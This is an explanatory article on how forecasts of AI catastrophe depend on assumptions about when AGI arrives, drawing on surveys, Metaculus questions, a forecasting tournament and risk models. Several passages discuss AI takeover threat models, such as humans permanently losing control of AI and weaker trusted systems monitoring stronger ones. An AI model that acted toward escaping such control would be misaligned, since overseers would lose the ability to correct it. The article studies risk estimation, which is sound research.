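# How forecasts of AI outcomes depend on timeline assumptions, and how to revise them after a missed prediction

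## What does a forecast of an AI outcome assume about dates?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern either when it will arrive or what it will lead to. A researcher might put the chance of AI that can do nearly any office job by 2035 at 40%, and the chance that AI drives humanity extinct this century at 5%. People often publish and discuss such figures separately. But advanced AI can cause extinction this century only if it exists this century, so the 5% depends on an assumption about dates, even if the researcher didn't state it. If that assumption changes, the 5% may have to change too.

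An *outcome forecast* is a probability that advanced AI leads to a stated result, such as human extinction or better lives for farm animals. The AI in question is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently and the differences matter a good deal. The *arrival date* is the date when that AI first exists.

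### A timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a forecaster can at most assign probabilities to different years. This probability distribution is the forecaster's *timeline*. In conversation, people often shorten it to a single year ("AGI in 2030"), and the listener has to guess whether that year is the median, the most likely year, or something else.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) analyzes it. The most likely year, the *mode*, is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. The *median*, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either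 side, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median is later than the mode because the distribution rises quickly and then declines over decades.

The long tail of late dates pulls the *mean*, the probability-weighted average date, much further. Ord's breakdown of the same curve by US presidential term allows a rough estimate: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the first three portions are placed at 2028, 2031 and 2035, another 14% in the early 2040s, and the last 10% averages 2060, the mean is about 2035. If the last 10% averages 2130 instead, the mean rises to about 2042, while the mode and the median do not change. The mean therefore depends heavily on how late the late cases are, which is the part of the curve that people know least about. Koby Lewis also points out in *What do you mean by a two-year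 AGI timeline* (2026) that any probability of AGI never arriving leaves the expected arrival date undefined. A forecaster can instead average over only the cases in which AGI arrives, or use the median, which is still defined as long as "never" has less than half the probability.

Mixing these statistics up has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* got its year from Kokotajlo's median, which stood at 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication in April 2025 the median had moved to 2028, and the team kept the scenario in 2027 partly because that was still his modal year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. Several newspapers later reported that he had pushed his forecast back. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they had set the old mode beside newer figures based on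 medians. Median against median, Kokotajlo had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a real change but about a year smaller than the one that the mismatched comparison suggests. (The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since brought its dates slightly forward again.)

### How one person can report both 3% and 10%

A forecaster might think that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and, whenever it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. If asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040, she would multiply 0.30 by 0.10 and answer 3%. With the same beliefs, she would answer 10% if asked how dangerous AGI is.

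Her 3% is a *fixed-date forecast*, the probability that the outcome happens by a stated year, whether or not the AI has arrived by then. Her 10% is an *arrival-conditional forecast*, the probability of the outcome given that the AI arrives, or arrives in a stated period. If she raises her probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% to 60%, the fixed-date forecast doubles to 6% and the arrival-conditional forecast stays at 10%. Someone who sees only the rise from 3% to 6% cannot tell whether she now expects AGI sooner or thinks it twice as dangerous, because a 30% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of the outcome given arrival also produce 6%.

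This example assumes that any catastrophe would come soon after the AI arrives. If half of the catastrophes that follow an arrival before 2040 happened after 2040, her fixed-date forecast would be 1.5%, and the 10% would again be unchanged. A fixed-date forecast therefore depends on both the arrival date and the delay between the AI's arrival and its effects.

The forecasting site Metaculus has used both forms of question. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) ties the deadline to the arrival of AGI, and 142 forecasters put the chance at 2% in a copy of the page from October 2025. The site listed it beside a question with a calendar deadline, whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which also stood at 2%. The matching estimates are little evidence that the forecasts agree, because the comparison depends on how likely AGI is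 to arrive at least five years before 2100. If one person gave both answers and put that chance at 80%, extinction within five years of AGI would account for 1.6 percentage points of the 2% on the calendar question. The other 0.4 would have to come from slower disasters, AI short of AGI, or disasters that leave a few thousand survivors, which the second question also counts. If the person put the chance at only 30%, extinction within five years of AGI would account for 0.6 points, and most of the 2% would have to come from other sources.

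### Adding up over periods

The forecaster above thought AGI equally risky whenever it came. She might instead think that AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2070, or less, and then one multiplication no longer does the job. She has to cut the future into periods and add:

P(O) = Σₜ P(Aₜ) × P(O | Aₜ)

O is the outcome, and P(O) is its probability. Aₜ is the event that the AI arrives in period t, so the values of P(Aₜ) together make up the forecaster's timeline. The bar means "given", so P(O | Aₜ) is the probability of the outcome if the AI arrives in period t. Σₜ means that she works out the product for every period and adds the results. The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so the last period is for AI that arrives after the horizon or never arrives.

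The table applies this to an invented case in which O is a catastrophe that AGI causes before 2100. Two forecasters share a timeline, but one thinks the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives, while the other thinks it is lower if AGI arrives later.

| AGI arrives | Probability | First forecaster: risk given arrival | Adds | Second forecaster: risk given arrival | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 14% | 4.2% |
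| 2040–2059 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 2060–2099 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.0% | | 8.0% |

Both forecasters report 8% by 2100, and 10% given that AGI arrives this century (8% divided by the 80% chance of arrival). If they learned that AGI would certainly arrive before 2040, the first would stay at 10% and the second would go to 14%. If they learned that it would arrive in the 2070s, the second would drop to 4%. A forecast conditional on arrival can therefore still depend on assumptions about dates. The second forecaster's 10% is an average of 14%, 10% and 4%, weighted by how likely she thinks AGI is to arrive in each period. Only the separate forecasts for each period don't depend on her timeline.

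The last row has a zero because AGI that has not arrived cannot cause a catastrophe. Outcomes that can happen without AGI need a nonzero entry there. For example, new laws could improve the lives of farm animals without AGI, so a forecast of better lives for them from any cause has to include a probability for the case in which AGI never comes.

### What p(doom) leaves out

Much public discussion of AI risk uses a single figure called *p(doom)*, the speaker's probability that AI ends in disaster. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the probabilities people mean by it: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that humanity dies shortly after AGI, and that humanity dies shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The first two are fixed-date forecasts. The other two are arrival-conditional, one on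 AGI and the other on superintelligence. Someone who believes that present methods will never produce AGI, but that AGI would be very hard to control, can consistently have a tiny p(doom) for 2030 and a large one for 2100.

The word "doom" is also unclear. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that the term combines three different events, AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value. A reader of King's post made the related complaint that the figure is not conditional on what people do about the risk, so the same term covers the probability under strict worldwide regulation and the probability under no regulation.

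Another reader proposed splitting the term into p(doom | AGI) and p(AGI), which is the sum above with a single period. A third doubted that this would help, because neither part has a base rate. That is a fair objection to the precision of the numbers but a weaker one to the split, because evidence about the two parts arrives at different times. Each year that passes with or without AGI is evidence about p(AGI), while direct evidence about what AGI does can't exist until AGI does. In scenarios where AI overpowers humanity within a few years of reaching human level, some of the distinctions no longer matter, because the risk just after AGI is nearly the same as the risk over all later time. Even in those scenarios, the risk by 2040 differs from the risk given AGI.

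### Dates can be conditional too

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on forecasting questions). It asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability was 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

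The panel's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 2050 figure is a median that applies only if AGI gets the panel's agreement this century, which has a probability of 80%. The same calculation gives an implied chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. An unconditional median needs 50%, which is 62.5% of the 80%, and a straight line between the panel's points for 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in about 2057. Reporting the 2050 figure as "experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050" is therefore wrong, and the error carries into outcome forecasts. If the risk given AGI is 10%, the wrong reading gives a 5% risk by 2050, while the panel's answers support 4%.

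The 2057 date is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of two questions, and the median of a group's combined answers need not equal the product of its separate medians. A panelist who gave AGI a 40% chance before 2100 has no unconditional median date this century. The panel was also forecasting when it would agree that a system was AGI, which might be some time after the system appears.

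### Which AI, and at what stage?

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses AGI mainly for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, with no limit on cost. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and think it plausible that powerful systems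 will exist by 2030.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and he gave Wiblin the same median in an August 2026 interview.

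The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades, even within one survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They attribute part of the 69-year gap to deployment, which full automation requires in addition to capability, and part to the wording of the questions, which can change answers on its own. They also separate three events a forecaster might be dating: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; products and workplaces adopt it; and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing,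 but software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming gaps that long for AI.

An outcome forecast needs the date of whatever would cause the outcome. For extinction, that may be the day a dangerous capability first exists, and a system too expensive to count as AGI on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could still have it. For the treatment of farm animals, widespread use probably matters more. The risk given arrival must also refer to the same threshold as the date. If a forecaster thinks the arrival of machines that outperform humans at every task would carry a 10% risk, then using the survey's 2047 median, she should put the risk by 2047 at 5%, ignoring any delay between arrival and outcome. If she uses the 2116 date with the same 10%, her forecast does not reach 5% until 2116, although her view of the danger has not changed.

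## How much do estimates of catastrophe change with the arrival date?

To add up risk over periods, a forecaster needs a separate probability of catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that there had been many surveys on the chance of an AI catastrophe or on timelines, but he knew of none on how the chance of catastrophe varies with when AGI arrives. In September 2022 he put that question to readers of two web forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

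### Five arrival periods

For each of five periods, Lifland asked for the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* if AGI arrived in that period. The term usually means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, and most people who use the term would also count a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control to AI.

Lifland's own estimates of the risk fell by five percentage points per period, from 65% if AGI arrives before 2025 to 45% if it arrives after 2060. He gave the periods probabilities of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%, which made the weighted average 50.45%, close to the overall risk of about 50% he had started with. He described the numbers as a very rough translation of his intuitions and concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

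Most of the other respondents thought they matter more. The table gives the median answer for each period, leaving out two people's second entries. One of the two was Kokotajlo, who voted on both forums without realizing they shared a poll. The last column comes from *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (Metaculus, 2022), a version of the question that opened on Metaculus in October 2022, as the page stood in November 2025.

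| AGI arrives | Answers in the thread | Median | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 40 | 72% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 41 | 65% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 39 | 45% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 40 | 31–34% | 45% | 15% |

The final median is a range because one of the duplicated respondents gave two different answers, 21% and 40%, and the result depends on which one is kept. The Metaculus figures are probably the combined forecast of the site's users, but they call for more caution because the site labels them "My Prediction" and their last period ends in 2099.

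Some people skipped questions, so part of the fall in the thread's medians could come from a change in who answered. For example, one respondent who gave 92% for 2025–2029 left the last question blank. But 37 people answered both for 2025–2029 and for 2060 or later, and their answers show much the same decline. Thirty-five of them gave a lower risk for the later period. The median fall was 38 percentage points, and the typical respondent's estimate for the later period was 44% of their estimate for the earlier one.

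Individuals varied a great deal around that. Some gave nearly the same estimate for every arrival date, mostly people who thought the risk low throughout: Quintin Pope's estimate fell from 6% for 2025–2029 to 4% for 2060 or later, and Joel Becker's from 10% to 9%. Kokotajlo's fell from 90% to 50%. The steepest declines were from 67% to 10% and from 98% to 25%. Two people thought later AGI more dangerous, and their estimates each rose by 27 points.

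The respondents volunteered on forums where worry about AI is common, so the medians are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The questions also left AGI undefined. If a respondent pictured a barely general system for 2027 and a far more capable one for 2065, their estimates would reflect the change in capability as well as the change in date.

### What else a late date implies

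On the LessWrong copy of Lifland's thread, a respondent with short timelines was surprised at how high his own answers for the later periods were. He still held his earlier view that humanity would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040, was right about timelines. But when he assumed that AGI arrives in 2042, he gave only part of his probability to worlds where Cotra had been basically right. He gave the rest to stranger worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful 15-year ban on AI, which ends when North Korea builds it. He guessed that these worlds were more dangerous because AI would be cheaper to make by then and its capabilities might jump faster.

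Two forecasters who differ only in their timelines can give different risks for the same arrival date, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both think that AGI in the 2040s would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it came through ordinary slow progress and a 70% risk if it came after a broken ban. The first forecaster expects AGI by 2030. She might think that if it arrived in the 2040s instead, there would be a 40% chance that a ban was the explanation. Her risk for the 2040s is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%, or 46%. The second forecaster expects AGI in the 2040s anyway and gives the ban only a 5% chance, so his risk is 32%.

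This qualifies the claim that period-by-period forecasts are independent of the timeline. The formula still works, because for each period it uses the probability of catastrophe that the forecaster would assign if she learned AGI had arrived then, including the effect of anything else she would infer from that news. However, one forecaster's figures can't simply be combined with another's timeline. The figures also don't measure how risky AGI would be if someone delayed it on purpose. A treaty that moved AGI from 2030 to 2045 would produce one particular kind of late arrival, and its risk could be well above or below the average for all late arrivals.

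A poll can reduce the problem by fixing the date and varying one other thing at a time. *Prediction Thread*, another forum poll, did this for AGI developed on 1 January 2030. Readers gave separate probabilities of an extinction-level catastrophe for a system built by a large technology company, by the US government or military, and by university researchers. They then did the same for a method resembling current training and for a new method. Lifland's poll has no such breakdown, so if a respondent's estimate falls from one period to the next, the drop could reflect time itself or a change in who she thinks would be building AGI by then.

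### AGI by 2070

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a second set of conditional forecasts, from people with better credentials as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another of the organizers' posts has the two numbers reversed. The participants made forecasts about many threats and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

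The organizers asked about extinction conditional on AGI only in a survey after the tournament ended. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Their criterion for transformative AI was a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. The table compares the median survey answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

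| Probability of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 multiplied the superforecasters' figure by more than four and the experts' by three. The first row is a fixed-date forecast, so assuming that AGI arrives raises it even for someone who thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The increases therefore don't show that the two groups consider early AGI much more dangerous than late AGI.

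Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks it would carry a 1% risk of extinction this century whenever it arrived. Her unconditional forecast of extinction is 0.225 × 1%, or 0.225%, and her forecast given AGI by 2070 is 1%. These match both of the superforecasters' medians, even though she doesn't think earlier AGI is worse. A second forecaster could match the experts' medians in the same way, with a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2100 and a 6% risk of extinction if it arrives.

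Those chances of AGI by 2100, 22.5% for the superforecasters and 33% for the AI experts, would fit the two groups' median probabilities of AGI by 2070 in the same survey, which were 13% and 20% according to Rose Hadshar's post with the institute on the tournament's timelines. But in the main tournament, superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. If that were the right probability of AGI to use, a forecaster who thought the arrival date made no difference would have to put the risk given AGI at only 0.3% to reach 0.225% overall. The answer of 1% for AGI by 2070 would then suggest that the forecaster who gave it thought early arrival more dangerous. The two definitions of AGI are clearly not equivalent, since the superforecasters who took the survey gave Bostrom's affirmation a 21% chance by 2050, more than they gave AGI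 on the survey's definition by 2070. Estimating the effect of the date from the survey would require their probability of AGI by 2100 on the survey's own definition, and preferably a separate risk for AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100.

Even the effect of AGI's arrival is hard to measure from these rows, because the two questions differ. Tournament participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Survey respondents were told to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction. Their question didn't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count. Superforecasters' estimate for AI was a fraction of one percent, so even small risks from other causes could account for a good part of the rise to 1%.

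The tournament and the survey also took place at different times. Tournament forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and the survey ran from November to the following February. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, after the tournament closed and while the survey was running. Survey respondents were not paid for accuracy and did not discuss the questions as a group. The groups were also small, with 78 superforecasters but only 23 AI experts for the conditional questions and 21 for the unconditional one. Replacing two or three of the experts could have changed their medians noticeably.

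The superforecasters' median answers aren't enough to work out how much of their 0.225% risk comes from paths other than AGI. Multiplying their 13% chance of AGI by their 1% risk given AGI yields 0.13%, which would leave 0.095 points for other paths, but the product of two medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose three forecasters give AGI chances of 5%, 13% and 60%, and risks given AGI of 10%, 0.5% and 1% respectively. Their medians are 13% and 1%, which multiply to 0.13%, but their individual products are 0.5%, 0.065% and 0.6%, with a median of 0.5%. Calculating the risk from other paths by subtraction would require each respondent's pair of answers.

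The rows for 2200 still assume AGI by 2070, but the extra century triples the superforecasters' estimate, from 1% to 3%, and raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The typical superforecaster seems to expect most of the risk to materialize slowly. For someone with that view, a 2100 deadline exaggerates the danger of early AGI relative to later AGI, because AGI that arrives in 2030 has 70 years to cause extinction before the deadline and AGI that arrives in 2065 has 35. Their forecast for 2100 would fall with later arrival even if AGI were equally dangerous in the long run.

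Setting the deadline a fixed number of years after AGI arrives avoids giving earlier arrivals more time for a catastrophe. The Metaculus question by will_aldred does this with a five-year deadline, but it collects only one probability for all arrival dates. Asking it separately for AGI in the late 2020s, the 2030s and the 2040s would show how the estimate changes with the arrival date, although it would miss the slow disasters that superforecasters seem to have in mind.

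Asking about a much longer period also reduces the effect of the arrival date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study that brought together AI skeptics and people concerned about AI. The two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Whether AGI takes 10 years or 80 hardly matters over a thousand years, so the gap should narrow if part of the disagreement about this century was about dates. But the long-run question also covered more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being, which could have narrowed the gap too. The study's headline numbers aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

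In the rows for transformative AI, the experts' estimate of risk by 2100 is half their estimate for AGI. Perhaps some of them thought that AI must have been under some control for the world economy to grow 15% in a year. With 23 respondents, the difference could equally be noise. The superforecasters gave the same medians under both definitions.

### Do people with earlier dates expect more danger?

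Some surveys record both a timeline and a risk estimate for each person, so we can check whether the two are correlated. In February 2026, the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, collected both from attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to it. The timelines were for AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical work. The risk estimates were for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

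The median risk estimate was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The median respondent expected an even chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the group chose a year from 2031 to 2036. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true relationship might be moderate or absent. If the standard deviation of the dates is about four years, as their spread suggests, the correlation corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points less risk for each year later that a respondent expected AGI. Two attendees whose dates were five years apart would then differ by seven or eight points on average, which is small compared with the differences among people who agree on the date.

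The correlation compares different people, and it can arise even if nobody's estimate depends on the date. Suppose some attendees think current methods will lead to AGI and are hard to control. They answer 2030 for AGI's arrival and 50% for the chance of catastrophe. Others think AGI needs new methods, which will be easier to control, and answer 2038 and 15%. The survey would show a negative correlation. But if an attendee from the first group learned that a chip shortage would delay AGI to 2038, she might well stay at 50%, since she would have learned nothing about the methods. Lifland's thread is better evidence because each person in it answered for several dates.

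The attendees were also a narrow group. In a comment on the published results, one critic said that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had pointed them to memos by the central figures behind those ideas before polling them. The organizers agreed that there was some effect of this kind but thought it was smaller than he did. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. Some did not count a handover to AI as disempowerment if human values kept a major influence on the future, and others thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction.

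### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no base rate for the effects of AGI, and nobody has a track record of predicting them accurately.

The estimates give this argument a lot of support. In the tournament, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecasts for extinction by AI this century were about one in a million and 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and individual estimates from near zero to near certainty. The tournament's organizers also found that the general public's median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they changed how the question presented probabilities.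 One participant recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. On Metaculus, the page with separate periods showed a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, while the question about extinction within five years of AGI stood at 2%. The two questions cover different outcomes and time spans, but those differences seem unlikely to fully explain a factor of 25.

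*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that subjective estimates are still useful for policy, and that the danger deserves attention when knowledgeable people, including some who built the systems, give it a substantial probability. That is a reasonable case for studying the risk, but it is little help to a government choosing between a policy that makes sense at a 3% chance of catastrophe and one that makes sense only at 60%.

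Differences between conditional forecasts can be informative even when the forecasts themselves are not, depending on how much of their error is shared. If a forecaster is too gloomy by about the same amount for every arrival date, the error cancels when you subtract one of her forecasts from another. If two forecasts each have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ at 20 points and ρ at 0.9, that is about 9 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is about 28 points, more than the typical error of either forecast.

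In Lifland's thread, 37 respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe both for AGI arriving in 2025–2029 and for AGI arriving in 2060 or later. Their early estimates ranged from 3% to 99%, and nearly everyone gave a lower figure for the later period. For the middle half of the group, the late risk was between 36% and 66% of the early one. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AGI is thus agree fairly well on what proportion of the danger would remain if it came decades later. They agree much less on the drop in percentage points, which ran from about 12 to 50 for the middle half, a spread nearly as wide as that of the risk estimates themselves.

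For policy, the drop in percentage points usually matters more than the proportional drop. A respondent whose estimate of catastrophe falls from 12% for an early arrival to 4% for a late one, and another whose estimate falls from 90% to 50%, both think the late arrival is much safer. But the second would accept far greater sacrifices to delay arrival, if she also thought a deliberate delay would reduce the risk as much. So even when we compare only the differences between estimates, unreliable estimates limit what we can conclude.

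The respondents' agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they read many of the same arguments about why extra time would help. If those arguments are wrong, the whole group is wrong in the same direction. The tournament's forecasters came from a wider range of backgrounds, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that they still underestimated AI progress over the following years, the superforecasters most of all. Events will not settle how much the date matters, because AGI can first arrive in only one of the five periods, and the answers for the other four will go untested.

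## Why might an earlier or later arrival change the outcome?

If AGI would be safer in 2045 than in 2030, the reason must be something people do in the intervening fifteen years, or a difference in who builds the AI, what methods they use, or how fast it improves after it arrives. Some of these factors favor a late arrival and others an early one. A forecaster who estimates a separate risk for each arrival period is implicitly weighing them against each other.

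### What more time could buy

The best-known argument for a later date is that it leaves more time for safety research, including *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The value of an extra year depends on how quickly research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much the rate affects the value of an extra year, using a scenario built from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

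At full speed in this scenario, the leading company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. To limit the risk to roughly 1% a month, safety research would have to make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip assigned to safety, so all of them take at least 17 months. Gan allows 12 months of delay, about the time a rival would need to catch up, so the company has 30 months in total. To meet the risk limit in that time, research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the halvings alone would take 34 months.

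A later date may also mean a slower *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. The faster loops will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would probably run on software alone, the fastest of the three. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to reach and will improve more slowly once it exists.

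A slow takeoff gives governments more warning and safety researchers more time with AI that is about as capable as people and still under control. Forethought argues that the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to monitor and train stronger ones, an approach that works less well if each new system is far more capable than the last.

If AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, science, philosophy and the design of institutions would also have eight or eighteen more years to improve, with help from AI at about today's level. Governments and companies would be used to AI by then and might make better decisions with it. But wider use would spread propaganda and make biological weapons easier to develop. Forethought only weakly expects the net effect to be good.

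### Why sooner might be safer

Today's leading systems learn first from a huge amount of human writing, so they gain a detailed understanding of human values before their developers train them to act on those values. Forethought argues that it would be much harder to teach these values to a hypothetical AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. The sooner AGI arrives, the more likely it is to come from current methods. If those methods are unusually safe, a long wait raises the risk that AGI will be built with less safe ones. This argument works only if training the AI to act on human values succeeds, because an AI can understand those values without sharing them.

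The arrival date could also affect which country leads in AI. Most of the leading AI projects are in the West, and the United States controls much of the supply chain for advanced chips. Given another decade or two, China might make such chips itself and build factories for them faster. Forethought considers this a disadvantage of later arrival because it expects that authoritarian governments would then control more of the future. The effect on extinction risk is less clear, because it depends on how carefully the leading country develops AI and how hard it has to race.

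Unused computing capacity is another reason to prefer an earlier date. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a *hardware overhang*, in which powerful chips are plentiful and cheap before anyone has built advanced AI. Many groups could then afford to build it, including some that couldn't afford a safety team, and races between them would be harder to prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that if a pause stopped AI development while chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have no experience with the intermediate systems. McAleese doesn't conclude that AI companies should hurry to use up the hardware, because hurrying would also reduce the time for alignment work.

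A later arrival of advanced AI leaves more time for something else to destroy civilization first. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars, stop pandemics and deflect asteroids. Whether this benefit of an earlier arrival outweighs the benefit of more safety research depends on how large those risks are compared with the risk from AI.

### McAleese's model of step and state risk

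A *state risk* accumulates as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, the chance of a nuclear war in the next fifty years is greater than the chance in the next five. A *step risk* comes all at once with some event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Bostrom introduced the distinction in 2014, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses Ord's term *transition risk* for step risk.

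McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk. Writing in 2022, he estimated a 50% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived that year. He chose this figure as a point between two others. Ord had estimated 10% for the century, assuming humanity would make a serious effort to reduce the danger, and McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or higher with no alignment work at all.

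He then assumes that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve. At that rate, superintelligence carries a 42% risk if it arrives in 2030 and 27% if it arrives in 2045. Once it arrives safely, it removes all the other risks.

Under the break-even rule, a year's delay lowers total risk if the extra research reduces AI risk by more than the extra year of exposure to other dangers adds. If AI risk falls by one percentage point a year, waiting is better than hurrying only if other dangers add less than about 1% a year.

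State risks are much smaller than that. McAleese uses Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe per century, which are about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together they add about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without much added risk.

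The case for hurrying therefore depends on the risk from other new technologies. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. McAleese notes that the combined risk, about 8%, is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concludes that hastening superintelligence might reduce total risk if the 8% estimate is too low or the danger is growing.

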